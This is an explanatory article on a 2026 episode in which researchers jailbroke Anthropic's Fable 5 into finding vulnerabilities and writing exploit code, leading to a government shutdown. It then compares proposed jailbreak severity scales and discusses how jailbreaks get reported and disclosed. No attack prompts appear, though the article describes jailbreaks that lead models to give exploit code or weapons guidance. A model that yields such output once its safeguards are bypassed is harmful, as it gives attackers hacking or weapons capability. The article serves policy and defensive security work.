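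On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm on Friday, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

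The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

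### How bad was it?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The jailbreak used three everyday words, according to Fortune (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. She agreed that the jailbreak was easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

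Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested (at least eight) could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing specific to Mythos. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken to technical staff involved, also thought the findings weren't unique to Anthropic's models. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable".

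The administration gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. According to a Semafor report that Nolan cites, the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access with it.

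A rating scale can't settle who refused whom, but the two sides also seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, and its test on other models is strong evidence that the output was ordinary. Officials seem to have been thinking about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other models posed no such threat because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. Someone who learns that three words got past the safeguards might reasonably wonder what a month of effort would produce, and trying the same task on weaker models doesn't answer that.

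Anthropic's own rules also leave some doubt. Its published list of cyber uses classes exploit development as a high-risk activity that its filters should block, and people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly concerned about the model's ability to write demonstration exploits. Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour routine defensive work. Both descriptions are accurate, because defenders use such exploits to understand and fix flaws.

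Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Anthropic's draft scale

One of Anthropic's complaints was that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

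- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It scores highest if it speeds up experts a great deal, and lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful part.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
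- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find gets 0.

The rater adds the four scores, and the sum determines the level, except that a capability gain of 0 always gives a rating of CJS-0. The rater may then raise the level, for example if the weakness will take a long time to fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but nobody may lower it. That seems a sensible precaution, since a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to rate them too low. The developer can still do so, however, by giving low scores on the four axes.

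*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples, in which a publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and an example of a database attack that common tutorials already explain rates CJS-0.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would also be rated CJS-0. The technique was very easy to use, but weaker models could do the same work, so it gave users no added capability. A government that disagreed would have had to say what Fable 5 had done that other models couldn't, rather than phone about an unspecified threat, and either side could have checked the answer within hours.

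### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic uses a real vulnerability to show that a jailbreak's rating depends on when it is rated. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find it. Before the flaw was public, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something extremely valuable. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds nothing and rates CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

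This is consistent with the rule against lowering a level, which applies within a single assessment. Someone who reassesses the jailbreak years later compares it with the tools available then.

A moving baseline makes sense if the aim is to measure uplift, but it can hide a risk that several developers create together. Suppose five companies each sell a model that a jailbreak can turn into a competent intruder into company networks. If raters count jailbroken models among the available tools, each of the five jailbreaks scores 0 for capability gain, because an attacker could use any of the other four models instead. Fixing all five would deprive attackers of a valuable capability, yet each company would record only an informational finding. Each company can fairly say that its model makes no difference, but a government that has to worry about all five can't use those scores to judge the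 combined risk.

### The Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. *The AI Security Landscape*, published testimony by the Forum's executive director, lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework covers jailbreaks that get past safeguards against cyberattacks, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

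Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes four ratings from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall result, so a jailbreak that gives an attacker almost nothing new can't rate high even if it is well known and easy to use, and one that gives an attacker a great deal can't get the lowest rating just because it is hard to find. The baseline moves as public tools improve, as in Anthropic's draft.

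While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which proposes that the government rate jailbreaks. One of its axes, "depth", has no counterpart in the companies' schemes. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, for a longer conversation, or for an agent carrying out a long task. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to agents. An attacker who wants a model to carry out a break-in from start to finish needs the harder kind, which works for agents.

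| What the rater judges | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
| How easily people can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
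| How long a task it can sustain | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

### Ease in place of probability

In the Forum's framework, likelihood means how easily someone could find and use the jailbreak, not the chance of an accident. Similarly, carmakers rate how feasible an attack is.

The substitution is practical because, on the day a report comes in, the developer can try the technique, count how many attempts it takes and search for it online, without having to guess how many criminals there are. In the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, the rating covers most of vulnerability, part of consequence and almost none of threat.

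Suppose one jailbreak gets working ransomware out of a model and another gets help with sabotaging a waterworks. Both take one prompt and are on the same forum, so they get the same likelihood rating. But the first will be used much more often, because far more people want to extort money than want to poison or cut off a town's water.

Ease of discovery can also change quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique known only to a trusted researcher scores 0 for discoverability, and it gets the full score once somebody posts it. A rating therefore reflects only what was public when the rater last checked. An analyst who uses one in a hazard analysis should include its date and the model version.

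### Adding up ranks

Scores like these are ordinal, meaning that a 3 is worse than a 2 by an unspecified amount. Adding them can rank risks in the wrong order.

Adding would be correct if each point on each axis multiplied the expected harm by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them. Anthropic describes its levels as "logarithmic in spirit", so it may have something like this in mind. But nothing guarantees that the steps are the same size on every axis. In an invented example, each point of capability gain multiplies the harm by 100 and each point for ease of discovery multiplies it by three, while everything else is equal:

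| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Ease of discovery | Total | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 100³ = 1,000,000 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 × 3³ = 2,700 |

B has the higher total, but A is about 370 times as harmful, so a developer who fixed them in order of total would fix the less harmful one first.

The Forum's floor and ceiling partly fix this, since B's low capability gain caps its rating and A's high capability gain sets a minimum for its own. They don't help when two jailbreaks have the same capability gain but differ on the other three ratings. Totals also hide differences, since 44 of the 256 possible combinations of four ratings from 0 to 3 add up to 6.

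Weighting the scores doesn't fix the problem either. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier measure that adds four numbers: the shares of vendors, models and subjects that a technique works on, weighted 0.25, 0.15 and 0.3, and the fidelity of the answers to the request, weighted 0.3. In its worked example, a technique that affects three vendors out of five, seven models out of ten and two subjects out of three, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. By the same formula, a technique that affected every vendor, model and subject but had only 10% fidelity would score 7.3. Most attackers would prefer the first technique, and multiplying the four unweighted numbers ranks it higher, at 0.22 against 0.10.

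### Is a rough scale better than none?

Anthropic concedes that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that a shared one is still useful for communicating roughly how serious a finding is. The June episode supports this. Anthropic, the government and Amazon took about two weeks to review the evidence together, and the model was offline throughout. A rough rating on the first afternoon might have been wrong, but it would have given the two sides something definite to argue about.

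Developers will also need to rate jailbreaks for as long as they sell models. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an assessment of Anthropic's proposal in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

The response a rating triggers matters at least as much as the rating's accuracy. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. CNAS wants the government to have a similar set of graduated responses, from a patch, to restricting a model to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. In June the government went almost directly to the most severe of these.

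A severity scale can work well for communication but badly for deciding what to fix, as software security has seen over about two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of each software flaw from 0 to 10, and companies and government agencies used these scores to set repair deadlines. However, research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since stopped basing federal deadlines on CVSS. It now uses a decision procedure designed to consider factors that a severity score leaves out, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

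So the reply works for the phone call between a company and a government, but it is much weaker for a developer with fifty reports and only enough staff to handle five.

### A severity score with a probability beside it

Software security now has a separate score for likelihood, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular flaw within the next 30 days. EPSS is fitted to records of what attackers did with earlier flaws. It uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw, along with observations from security companies. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that follow EPSS can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs.

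Suppose one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of being exploited this month, while another has a severity of 7 and a 30% chance. A company with time to fix only one should choose the second, unless the first would do hundreds of times more damage. Ranking by severity alone would put the first ahead. EPSS, however, doesn't account for the particular company's circumstances, such as whether the affected machine holds payroll data.

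Jailbreaks have no equivalent of EPSS, which estimates the probability that a software vulnerability will be exploited. Building one would require a public catalogue of jailbreaks and a record of which ones attackers used, but the best evidence of use is in developers' private logs. "Use" would also need a definition, because many people who try a famous jailbreak are only curious. Each model update would make some of the old records irrelevant.

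A developer could start by estimating probabilities from its own data. Suppose that in one year it gave 40 jailbreaks a high likelihood rating, and 10 of them turned up in real misuse within 30 days. The next jailbreak with a high rating would then have an estimated 25% chance of turning up in misuse within 30 days, with a plausible range from about 14% to 40%. If jailbreaks with low ratings turned up just as often, the developer would know that its ratings didn't measure the likelihood of misuse.

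Rating the jailbreak alone also leaves out where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is a very different event in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's live systems. The public chat assistant and the office assistant could run on the same model and be vulnerable to the same rated jailbreak, yet need different entries in their hazard analyses. A prompt injection that made the office assistant send out the payroll would fit neither scale well, since both measure how much hacking ability a user gets from a model.

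### Nowhere to send a report

A developer can rate only the jailbreaks it hears about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have no dependable way to report the jailbreaks they find. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which priced universal jailbreaks on four companies' models. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

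As of August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers had to be accepted into them. Participants signed confidentiality agreements that covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that such problems need long-term work and that a disclosure programme isn't the right remedy, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a technique.

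The confidentiality agreements also cause a problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a researcher who has reported such a jailbreak to OpenAI may then warn Anthropic. The jailbreaks that work on the most models may therefore take the industry longest to fix.

Their main exception is the channel Anthropic opened for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June episode. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Submitters can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down a model over a cyber jailbreak, not a biological one.

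How a jailbreak is reported affects its rating. A researcher with a safe reporting channel keeps the technique private, so its discoverability score stays at or near 0 while the developer works on a fix. A researcher who gets no answer may post the technique on social media to force a response, which raises the score to the maximum.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that developers grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, even though admitting to a universal jailbreak would embarrass them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about scales owned by the companies whose models are being rated, and favours moving them to an independent body such as OWASP. Its author discloses that he helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI vulnerabilities. The same objection could be made against the Forum's framework, because the Forum's members make most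 of the models it will be used to rate.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would take in jailbreaks all year round, grade them by one public standard, warn every affected company at once and allow the researcher to publish after a fixed delay. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the repairs take. Estimating how likely attackers are to use a jailbreak, as EPSS does for software flaws, would require such records and evidence of which jailbreaks attackers went on to use.
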